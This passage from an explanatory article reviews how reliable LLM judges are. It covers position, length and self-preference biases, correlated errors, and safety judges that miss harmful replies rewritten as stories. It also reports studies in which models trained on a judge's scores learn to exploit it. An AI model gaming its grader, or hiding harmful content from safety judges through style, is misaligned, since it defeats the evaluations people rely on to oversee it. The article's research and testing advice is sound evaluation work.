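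Newer judges have barely improved on this. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench. They agreed with people on 79% to 85% of comparisons without ties, but their Cohen's kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, which the paper gives as the reason, can explain only part of the gap. If guessing is right a third of the time, 85% agreement still gives a kappa of 0.77. By the same calculation, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to about 67% agreement, almost the same as GPT-4's 66% in 2023, so the gap probably comes mostly from ties, which the kappas seem to include. The lack of progress probably reflects disagreement among the people, because the same judges had kappas from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, where the answers are objectively right or wrong.

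### Swapping two replies

To measure the effect of order, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed judges the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 made the same choice both times in 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. In most of the other pairs, the judge favoured whichever answer came first. Claude-v1 was partly responding to the label "Assistant A", since renaming the assistants reduced the share of pairs in which it favoured the first answer from 75% to 11%. The test was hard because even people could not always tell the two answers apart.

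The two ways to report the effect of order can give very different impressions. In this invented example, two judges each compare 100 pairs in both orders, without ties.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Same reply chosen in both orders | 80 | 80 |
| First position chosen both times | 20 | 10 |
| Second position chosen both times | 0 | 10 |
| Flip rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share of all verdicts for the first position | 60% | 50% |

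Judge B has no position bias on average, yet its verdicts depend on order just as often as Judge A's.

Norman and colleagues measured how often judges chose the reply shown first and how often their verdicts flipped when the replies were swapped. On MT-Bench, the share of verdicts for the first reply was within half a percentage point of 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but 8 points away for GPT-5.4 and 19 points away for Qwen 3 8B. Small differences between judges mean little here, because ties probably affect the calculation. Without ties, the distance from 50% could not exceed half the flip rate, but for Llama 3.3 70B the distance is 5.7 points and the flip rate is 7.7%. The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions. Order seems to matter most when a judge has trouble telling which reply is better.

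The direction of position bias also varies with the model and the material. The judges of 2023 mostly favoured the first position. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the summaries in 908 pairs, and that in 87% of these it chose whichever summary came second. On MT-Bench, the same model's share of verdicts for the first position was only 4 percentage points from 50%. A developer therefore has to measure a judge's position bias on the material it will score, rather than rely on published figures.

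The usual remedy for order bias is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same reply wins twice. This prevents a preference for one position from helping either system, but it doubles the number of judgments and leaves a pair undecided whenever the verdict flips. For the least consistent judge of summaries, that would be more than half the pairs. Assigning the order at random takes only one judgment per pair and cancels the bias on average, though individual verdicts can still be wrong. Neither method removes a preference for length or style.

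Letting the judge answer "Equal" can make the effect of reply order look smaller than it is. If a judge answers "Equal" in one order and picks a reply in the other, order has affected the verdict even though the judge has not reversed its choice. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* therefore counts these cases separately from strict reversals.

### Longer replies

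To test whether judges prefer longer answers, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded list in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two.

Norman and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to length has since fallen substantially. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. But they used the models' answers unedited and did not control for quality. If the longer answers were better on average, a fair judge would show a positive correlation, so a correlation near zero could mean that the judges penalised length. They also warn that they tried only one prompt, and they do not claim that the bias has gone.

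The best comparison with people on multi-turn conversation comes from *MTalk-Bench* (2025), in which people and three LLM judges compared replies in spoken dialogues.

| | Chose the first reply | Chose the longer reply |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49.1% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 51.5% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4% | 52.0% |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 48.5% | 58.6% |

The paper's figures don't support its conclusion that LLM judges overvalue length more than people do. Gemini chose the longer reply less often than people did, and the confidence intervals for Qwen and people overlap. All the judges, human and LLM, chose the longer reply slightly more than half the time, which could just mean that longer replies were slightly better.

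Length control uses statistics to estimate what the judge would have decided if both replies had been equally long. Suppose one chatbot wins 60 of 100 comparisons, but only 20 of the 40 in which the replies are about the same length. A length-controlled result would be close to 50%. That is fair if the extra words in the other 60 comparisons were padding, but not if they were steps the user needed. The right correction also depends on the type of conversation, since longer conversations tended to be better when strangers chatted and worse when someone called to book a flight. A padding test avoids this problem by lengthening a reply without changing its content, but it only covers the kind of padding the tester thought of.

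### Rewording the prompt and repeating the call

A judge can also change its verdict on identical input, because its output is usually generated partly at random. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same pair. For the median pair, the figure was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge exceeded 20% on eight pairs.

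These figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, and the judges' average scores for the two sets were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The order of the answers also varied at random between calls, so position may have caused some of the flips.

Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases (ten questions with two judges each). This is weak evidence because the sample is small and each majority came from 20 calls, so close majorities could have changed by chance. Still, a developer who has tried only one prompt does not know how much the verdict depends on its wording.

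Calling the judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random variation. In Yagubyan's data, 11 calls were enough, on average, to match the majority verdict of all 50 calls with 95% probability. Close pairs need more calls. If a judge prefers one reply in 60% of calls, a majority of 11 will choose that reply only 75% of the time.

Repeating a judgement does not reduce bias, since a judge that always chooses the first reply gives perfectly repeatable verdicts. Norman and colleagues found a milder case in Qwen 3 8B, which had the strongest position bias of their 21 judges and a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means every repeat gives the same verdict.

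Scale AI's *Smoothing Out LLM Variance* reports that results from the same judge-scored test of AI agents could also differ by 10% to 15% from one day to the next. Scoring the old version of a chatbot again alongside the new one is therefore safer than relying on the old version's scores from last month.

### Does a judge favour its own replies?

In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4's answers had a win rate about 10% higher when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were. For Claude-v1 the difference was 25%, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some other models, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to say whether the judges preferred their own answers.

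A judge may also rate its own replies highly because they are good. To rule this out, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked at replies that had failed a yes/no requirement and measured how often judges wrongly passed them:

$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

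A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The study tested 12 judges on instructions that a program can check (such as "no commas"), on coding problems and on HealthBench, a set of medical chats. The table shows these results beside those from MT-Bench and Hy-MultiTurn, the benchmark of long Chinese dialogues on which three judges agreed closely.

| Study | What the judge decides | Credit for its own or its family's replies |
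|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Which answer is better | Win rate up 10% (GPT-4) and 25% (Claude-v1), none for GPT-3.5 |
| Pombal and colleagues, instructions | Whether a reply follows an instruction | Ratios of 0.98 to 1.47 |
| Pombal and colleagues, code | Whether a program passes a test | Ratios of 0.83 to 20 |
| Pombal and colleagues, medical chat | Whether a reply meets a criterion | Ratios of 0.71 to 1.54 |
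| *Hy-MultiTurn* | Whether a reply contains a required point | 0.4 percentage points, not significant |

The ratio of 20 is for GPT-5, which judged code correctly 97% of the time. It passed very few of other models' faulty programs, so passing even a modest number of its own would produce a large ratio. GPT-5 may pass its own faulty programs because it misses the same mistakes it missed when writing them, not because it favours its own work. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did better when judging conversations they had written for RankJudge, but they had planted the flaws in those conversations on purpose. Whatever the cause, a model that misses its own mistakes will give itself too high a score.

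Medical chat is closer to ordinary dialogue, and the results there are less one-sided. These chats have no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with the majority vote of five models. Five of the 12 judges had ratios below 1, which means they were stricter with their own replies. Self-preference still shifted some models' scores by up to 10 points, enough to change a ranking.

Hy-MultiTurn leaves less room for such bias. In one of its conversations, a user mentions cat hair on the couch and, more than 40 turns later, asks for flower recommendations, suggesting lilies, which are poisonous to cats. The judge does not say how good the reply is. It answers yes or no to separate questions, such as whether the reply warns about the lilies. Each question has a weight *w*, and the "importance" score is the weighted share of requirements that the reply meets (the set *H*):

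$$\text{importance} = \frac{\sum_{i \in H} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A judge that only checks whether a reply contains specific items, such as a warning, cannot give extra credit for the style of its own model family without marking a missing item as present. In an open comparison, a bias toward that style could decide the verdict.

The yes/no format alone does not prevent bias, since Pombal and colleagues found self-preference with that format too. A more important difference may be that Hy-MultiTurn states what a correct reply must contain, while a judge of code has to work out whether a program will pass. In some tasks, a reply also scores zero if it fails one particular question, such as whether the list is free of plants that are poisonous to cats. Bias is less likely on a question this clear, but a single wrong answer from the judge would greatly change the score.

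The researchers had to allow for a judge's general leniency when estimating how much extra credit it gave its own family. Qwen 3.6 scored models an average of 2.8 points above the three-judge mean. It scored one version of Qwen 3.6 Plus 1.9 points above the mean and another 3.7 points above, so compared with its usual leniency, it was slightly harsh on the first and slightly generous to the second. Only six of the 22 tested configurations came from a judge's family, so the study could easily have missed a small preference.

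### When several judges agree

Hy-MultiTurn's judges agreed closely, but judges can agree and still be wrong. Suppose three judges check 20 lists of flowers for plants that are poisonous to cats. Ten lists are safe, six include lilies and four include hyacinths, which are also poisonous. If all three judges flag lilies but miss hyacinths, they will agree on every list and have a kappa of 1.00, yet they will pass four of the ten dangerous lists.

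Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often this happens. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened less than once. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth from the average correlation between their errors, $\bar\phi$:

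$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only about 2.6 effective votes. People also disagreed on many of these items, so some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable minority views. But Kohli found almost the same number of effective votes, 2.0, when the judges chose the better of two replies.

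*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed using a panel of different models instead of a single large judge. A panel can cancel out individual judges' quirks, and averaging evens out differences in leniency. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%, but on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel. This comparison favours the single judge, because Kohli used the correct answers to identify the best one, and a developer without those answers would not know which judge to pick.

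A majority vote can even make verdicts less accurate if most judges miss the same kind of flaw. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, for example, the 14 judges of feedback on students' programs caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If each judge caught 25% independently, at least eight of the 14 would reject an invalid item only 1% of the time. Rejecting an item when at least four judges object would catch 48% of invalid items, and if each judge wrongly rejects 4% of valid items, this rule would reject only about 0.2% of valid ones. In AICET's data, majority voting reduced the worst-case error from 17.6% to 14.8%, while the four-judge veto reduced it to 2.8%. The right number of objections depends on the judges, so a developer has to set it using items with known answers.

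### Google's audit method

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a three-part method for auditing LLM judges that Google published in October 2026. The first part tests stability. The developer runs the judge several times on the same reply and calculates how much the scores vary. Google treats large variation as a sign that the scoring instructions are ambiguous.

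The second part compares the judge with human experts using chance-corrected agreement. Google warns that raw agreement can make a lenient judge look more reliable than it is when most of the test replies are good.

In the third part, separate judges can each score one quality, such as accuracy or tone, so that polished writing does not raise the accuracy score. The developer also runs at least two different models on the same replies and looks for replies on which their verdicts differ.

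The method covers random variation, leniency and the quirks of individual models but, as Lagonsin describes it, does not include replies with known flaws. The judge in the earlier example that missed both falsehoods among 92 replies could therefore pass all three parts if its scores were stable and the second model missed the same falsehoods.

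## What goes wrong when an untested judge is relied on?

An untested judge can lead a developer to release the worse of two similar chatbots, or to report a gain in safety that did not happen. Its errors do more harm when developers also use it to choose the replies users see or to train a model.

### Ranking systems that are nearly alike

Developers mostly compare versions of the same chatbot, which differ only slightly in quality. But judges are usually tested on systems that differ widely, which are much easier to rank. In this invented example, people and a judge each score five chatbots from 0 to 100.

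| Chatbot | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 70 |
| B | 71 | 72 |
| C | 70 | 69 |
| D | 69 | 71 |
| E | 40 | 45 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.99 over all five chatbots but falls to 0 when E is removed. Spearman's correlation falls from 0.50 to 0, and Kendall's from 0.40 to 0. The judge's scores show that E is poor but give no information about the order of the other four. A developer who replaced C with D would see the judge's score rise by two points, although people rate D one point lower.

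Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, checked eight popular automatic evaluators for this problem. One of them, AlpacaEval, gives a model 805 prompts and has an LLM judge compare each answer with one from a fixed reference model. The tested model's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins. AlpacaEval's developers had reported a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The paper found that over 90% of recent papers on preference optimisation (training a model on choices between replies) reported results only from AlpacaEval.

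The researchers used the May 2024 Chatbot Arena ranking as the human standard. They calculated Kendall's τ over all pairs of models, then only over pairs whose scores on the evaluator were close. Scores counted as close if they differed by less than 2 points, about the size of the gains that recent papers reported, or by less than 0.5 on MT-Bench's ten-point scale.

| Evaluator | Kendall, all pairs | Kendall, close pairs |
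|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.869 | 0.196 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 0.319 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.207 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 0.076 |
| MT-Bench | 0.788 | 0.349 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.869 means that the evaluator and people order 93% of pairs the same way, and a τ of 0.196 means that they agree on 60%, where guessing would give 50%. For length-controlled AlpacaEval, τ rises to 0.517 for gaps under 5 points and 0.730 for gaps under 10.

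Some of the drop in correlation is unavoidable, because the human ranking is also uncertain when two models are nearly equal, and even an excellent judge would disagree with it on some pairs. There are also few enough close pairs for chance to matter, since AlpacaEval's τ is higher for gaps under 1 point (0.280) than for gaps under 2 points. The models and judges are also old now. Even so, the overall correlation is not evidence that a judge can detect small gains.

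Comparing models only with a single reference model also introduces error into such rankings. When Xu and colleagues ranked models this way using human votes alone, Kendall's correlation with the full human ranking was between 0.40 and 0.58, depending on the reference. A very strong reference model beats two weak models almost every time, so both score near zero and the evaluator cannot tell which is better.

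### Do the errors average out?

If an imperfect judge's errors are random, they hardly matter over thousands of verdicts. Suppose chatbot A is better than chatbot B by 0.1 on a five-point scale, and the scores of individual replies have a standard deviation of 1. With *n* replies from each chatbot, the standard error of the difference between their average scores is $\sqrt{2/n}$, which shrinks as *n* grows.

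Suppose the judge also adds 0.2 to the score of each of B's replies because of their style. B then leads by 0.1 on average, and scoring more replies only makes that lead look more certain.

| Replies from each chatbot | Standard error | Chance that A wins, random errors only | Chance that A wins, with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.141 | 76% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 99% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

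A judge's systematic error can distort the ranking only if it favours some systems over others. As Arbuzov points out in *Decision System Engineering* (2026), a bias that raises every system's score equally cannot change the winner.

Current judges show both kinds of error. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems, each in both orders. Human voters had a clear favourite in 23 pairs of systems. The last column below counts the pairs for which the judge picked that favourite in fewer than 95% of random samples, even with samples of up to 100 verdicts.

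| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Kendall with the human ranking | Pairs not settled, of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 16 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku often disagreed with individual voters, but most of those disagreements averaged out. On 22 of the 23 pairs, 25 verdicts from either judge were enough, while eight pairs needed 50 or more human votes. More verdicts did not solve the problem for Luna, which scored Anthropic's models 0.245 higher than voters did, on a scale where a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5. Opus and Sonnet also favored Anthropic's models, but less, and ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters put it seventh.

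The voters may be wrong. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual users do. Luna also ran with its reasoning switched off, which may explain its poor results. Still, a developer who wants to know which system users will prefer could get very different answers from these five judges, and could not tell from the verdicts alone which to believe.

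Checking the result with a second judge only partly helped. Haiku and Luna reached the same clear conclusion on eight of the 23 pairs and matched the voters on seven of those, but the other 15 pairs were left without a conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs but shared one wrong conclusion.

### Measuring safety

Safety comparisons can go wrong in the same way, because a judge may make more errors on one model's replies than on another's. In a typical safety test, researchers send a model harmful requests and a judge decides whether each reply is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four such judges against 6,642 human labels on replies from four models.

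The researchers labelled 2,370 of the replies themselves and hired workers to label the other 4,272. The workers first had to pass a short quiz. Labels ran from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance, and anything from 3 up counted as harmful. A reply could count as harmful even if its information was wrong, because the labels measured willingness to comply. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the workers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the decisions about whether a reply was harmful.

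On a balanced set, where guessing would be right half the time, the judges' accuracy depended heavily on which model wrote the replies. The HarmBench judge correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Replies from smaller models were slightly harder to judge overall. When three judges were all wrong about a reply, the fourth was usually wrong too, with an accuracy as low as 17%.

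These figures do not mean that safety judges are coin flips on everything. People labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, so the set leaves out most of the obvious refusals that any judge would get right. The sample is informative about flags, however. People apparently found only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, or 22%. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong counts, but it also reports that labels became rarer from harmless to harmful.)

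A judge's false alarms can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose a judge flags 40% of one model's replies and 30% of another's, and people confirm a quarter of the flags on the first model and two thirds of those on the second. The confirmed rates are 10% and 20%, so the model that looked less safe produced half as many confirmed harmful replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* applied this correction for false alarms to the results of several published methods of testing models. In one comparison, the method that had seemed to expose the most harm fell to last place. The correction does not add the harmful replies that the judge missed.

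Many safety tests also collect several replies to each request and count a failure if the judge flags any of them. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies will then raise at least one false alarm in 63% of sets of 100 harmless replies, if the errors are independent. A test that collects more replies therefore finds more apparent failures even if the model is equally safe. (In a live product, false alarms have a different cost, since they block sound replies.)

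The style of a reply can cause the opposite error. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 replies, half of them harmful, and had an LLM rewrite them as bullet points, news reports or stories without changing their meaning. A person labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels and matched at least 99% of those labels in every style.

The researchers measured the false negative rate, which is the share of harmful replies that a judge passes as safe, and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless replies that it flags.

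| Judge | False negatives, original | False negatives, story | False positives, original | False positives, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| LLaMA Guard | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

When the same replies were retold as stories, the HarmBench judge missed 18 of the 50 harmful ones instead of 6, a rise of 0.24 in its false negative rate. Its overall accuracy fell only from 83% to 75%, because it also raised fewer false alarms. In total, it flagged about 55 of the 100 original replies but only 39 of the retold ones. A developer who used this judge to compare two equally harmful chatbots, one that replies plainly and one that often tells stories, would probably conclude that the storytelling one was safer.

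The smaller changes in the table are uncertain because there were only 50 harmful replies. Bullet points made little difference to any judge. LLaMA Guard did not miss more harm in stories, so the effect of style has to be measured for each judge.

Giving the judge a better definition of harm does not always correct such habits. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety differed from their existing assumptions.

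### Choosing the highest score

Some chatbots write several replies to each message, and a judge picks the one to send. This method, called best-of-*n* selection, favours good replies, but it also favours replies that the judge overrates, as in this invented example.

| Reply | True quality | Judge's error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | -0.3 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 3.5 | +0.1 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2.5 | +1.6 | 4.1 |
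| 4 | 3.0 | -1.4 | 1.6 |

The judge's errors average zero, so its average score for the four replies is correct. But the judge picks reply 3, the worst of them, because its score has the largest positive error. The correct average does not help, because the chatbot sends only one reply.

Picking the reply with the highest score still helps on average if the judge's errors are random. Suppose true quality and the judge's errors both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of four replies is then, on average, 1.03 points better than a typical reply. The highest-scoring reply has a score 1.46 points above average but is only 0.73 points better, so half of its apparent lead is error.

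A judge's systematic errors can do harm when the judge is used to select replies. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's replies are fluent falsehoods, and the judge gives each of them a 5 instead of a 1, while no true reply gets more than a 4. In an ordinary evaluation, this error raises the chatbot's average score by 0.2. If the judge instead chooses which of several candidate replies to send, it will choose a falsehood whenever there is one, so the chance of sending a falsehood grows with the number of candidates.

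| Candidates | Chance that the judge picks a falsehood |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

The search that found highly scored but irrelevant tweets for ADEM was an extreme case, with 470,000 candidates for each conversation.

A judge's overall correlation with reference scores is a poor guide to how well it picks the best reply. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four replies to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all replies, but choosing the reply it scored highest gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. It picked the best reply 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice.

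Most of the variation in scores was between prompts. Some prompts get good replies from every model and others get poor ones, so a judge can achieve a fair correlation by telling these prompts apart. That does not help it choose between replies to the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27. If quality and scores follow bell curves, the share of the possible improvement that a judge achieves equals the correlation within prompts. That share would be 27%, close to the 21% that Landesberg measured.

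Ties made the choice harder, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both replies the same score in two thirds of the pairs it could have separated. When Landesberg showed it both replies together, it achieved 61% of the possible improvement, compared with 21% when it scored the replies in the same pairs separately. GPT-5 would probably achieve less than 61% in ordinary use, because choosing between two replies is easier than choosing among four, and 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful reply. The reference scores came with the dataset, and Landesberg does not show that they reflect human ratings.

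*Time to REFLECT* (2026) also found that judges of research agents were less accurate at picking the sound result when it was presented with four to seven flawed results than with one. Part of the drop occurs because a guess is less likely to be right when there are more options.

The same selection effect occurs when a developer tries many changes to a chatbot and keeps those that raise the judge's score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the mathematics for a harmful change. Suppose each change lowers quality by one point, and random error in measuring its effect has a standard deviation of one point. About 16% of such changes will appear to be improvements, so a developer who tried 20 would keep about three. The changes that appear to be improvements will show an average gain of 0.53 points, even though each one lowers quality by a point.

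A judge's errors can also inflate the winning score on a leaderboard. Arbuzov calculates this effect for one judge that scores 20 equally good models and has both random errors and biases toward particular models. With the chosen settings, if every model truly succeeded half the time, the winner's score would suggest a success rate of about 89%. Using ten judges with unrelated biases would reduce that to 66%. If their biases correlated at 0.9, ten judges would reduce it only to 74%, and no number of judges would get it below 71%. These figures come from a theoretical model, so they show how the errors combine but not how large they are on any real leaderboard.

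### Training on the judge's scores

Training can repeat this selection many thousands of times. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to a prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the judge overrates a certain kind of reply, the model learns to produce more of it. The judge then has more of these replies to score, so its occasional errors become frequent.

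Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the reference judge. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, then used those judges to train other models. When the small judges scored replies without reasoning first, the scores they gave kept rising during training, while the reference judge's scores for the same models began to fall. A developer who watched only the small judges' scores would have missed the decline.

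Models trained with reasoning judges also earned high scores from the reference judge, but the study found that automatic graders can give high scores to replies that do not do the task at all. A second LLM judge is therefore not a sufficient check on the first.

The usual test had shown little sign of this difference. After training on the reference judge's scores, the small judges that reasoned agreed with the reference judge about as well as those that didn't reason, when tested on a fixed set of replies. But those replies came from ordinary models, not from models that had learned over hundreds of training steps what the judge rewards.

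A more accurate judge does not always train a better model. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a judge that gave either a true/false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10 on each requirement. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true/false verdicts in all four settings, yet produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings led to fewer ties, and the model learns nothing from a group of replies that all get the same score. The gains were small, at most about 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and another LLM did the final grading.

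## How should a judge be tested before it is relied on?

A developer should test a judge on conversations from the chatbot it will score, comparing its verdicts with human labels and checking whether it catches deliberately planted flaws. The developer should decide beforehand which results would rule the judge out. Even a judge that catches all 50 planted flaws in a test may miss 6% of flaws like them. If flaws are very rare, nearly all of a judge's flags can be false even when it wrongly flags only 2% of sound replies.

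### Start from the decision

The purpose of a score determines which errors matter. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, therefore tells evaluators to decide on the purpose first. For instance, if a judge is too lenient toward all replies, that matters when it decides which replies to block, but not when it only compares two versions of a chatbot.

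Suppose a hotel chain has a booking chatbot and wants a judge to help decide whether each new version can go live. The developers might hold back any version that fails seriously in more than 5% of conversations. They would then have to define a serious failure, for example an invented refund policy, a wrong date or a booking the guest never confirmed.

### Two sets of test conversations

The first set is a random sample of the chatbot's own conversations, which two people label independently. Results from other data are a poor substitute, because a judge's accuracy can vary between datasets. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on whether answers matched their source documents, using data from 12 collections. It measured how often a judge scored a supported answer above an unsupported one, where guessing gives 0.5. GPT-4o reached 0.78 overall, but ranged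 from 0.62 to 0.88 depending on the collection. The cheaper GPT-4.1-nano reached only 0.60, although all its outputs were in the correct format.

Zeloni and colleagues require at least 30 labelled cases for a rough check and 100 or more for a real decision, with at least 30% of the cases in the rarer class. The hotel would have to add failure cases to reach that share. The enriched set is good for measuring sensitivity and specificity but can't show how common failures are, so the hotel still needs the random sample.

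The second set contains planted flaws, with separate examples for each failure that matters. The hotel's developers could change a date in some sound conversations and insert a false refund policy in others. They should include both obvious and subtle flaws and have people confirm that each change does harm. They also need edited conversations that are still sound, because otherwise a judge could pass just by detecting the edits.

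Results from the two sets should stay separate. Suppose the hotel's judge agrees with people on 96 of 100 ordinary conversations but catches only 5 of 25 planted wrong dates. Its pooled accuracy is 81%, even though it misses four in five of the wrong dates. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge's labels for whether responses were faithful matched the researchers' on 102 of 105 responses, but the judge had called every response faithful and missed all three inaccurate ones.

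The judge's prompt should be tuned on conversations outside both sets, and the sets should be used only after the prompt is final. Suppose a developer instead tries 20 prompts on the same 50 planted flaws, and each prompt would really catch 80% of such flaws. If the results are independent, the best prompt will seem to catch about 90%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that even informal changes, such as looking at disagreements and adjusting the prompt, inflate scores in this way.

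### How much does a perfect result prove?

A judge that catches all 50 flaws of some kind in a test may still miss up to about 6% of such flaws, at the usual 95% confidence. If its miss rate is $m$, its chance of catching $n$ flaws in a row is $(1-m)^n$, which is about 5% when $m$ is 6% and $n$ is 50. More generally, by the rule of three, a judge that catches all $n$ flaws could still have a miss rate as high as about $3/n$.

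The same reasoning gives the number of planted flaws a developer needs.

| Misses in the test | Flaws needed to show a miss rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

These numbers are valid only if the flaws are independent. Fifty wrong dates made from the same five conversations provide much less evidence than fifty made from fifty different conversations.

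The worse end of the judge's confidence interval, rather than its observed score, should meet the pass mark. If the hotel needs a judge that misses fewer than 10% of wrong dates, catching 45 of 50 is not enough, because the true miss rate could plausibly be 22%. Zeloni and colleagues let a judge block a release only if its confidence interval is narrow enough and the lower end is high enough. Until then, the cases it flags only go to a person for review. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) similarly uses a stricter threshold when certifying that a model's failure rate is below a limit, to allow for the small number of labels used to estimate the judge's error rates.

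*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends setting such thresholds in advance, such as a correlation above 0.7. A correlation threshold would not be enough for the hotel, since a judge's scores can correlate well with people's scores even if the judge misses every wrong date.

### From flags to failures

The share of conversations that a judge flags is not the share that are flawed, because the judge misses some flaws and raises some false alarms. If its sensitivity and specificity are known, simple arithmetic can correct for both:

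$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{share flagged} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose the hotel's judge flags 17% of conversations and has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The corrected rate is (0.17 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.07/0.7, or 10%. As a check, if 100 of 1,000 conversations are flawed, the judge flags 80 of them and 90 of the 900 sound ones, which makes 170 flags, or 17%.

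Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan-Gladen correction, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges and show how to calculate the uncertainty. If *f* is the share flagged among *n* conversations, θ the corrected rate, *s* the sensitivity measured on $m_1$ flawed conversations and *c* the specificity measured on $m_0$ sound ones, the standard error is approximately

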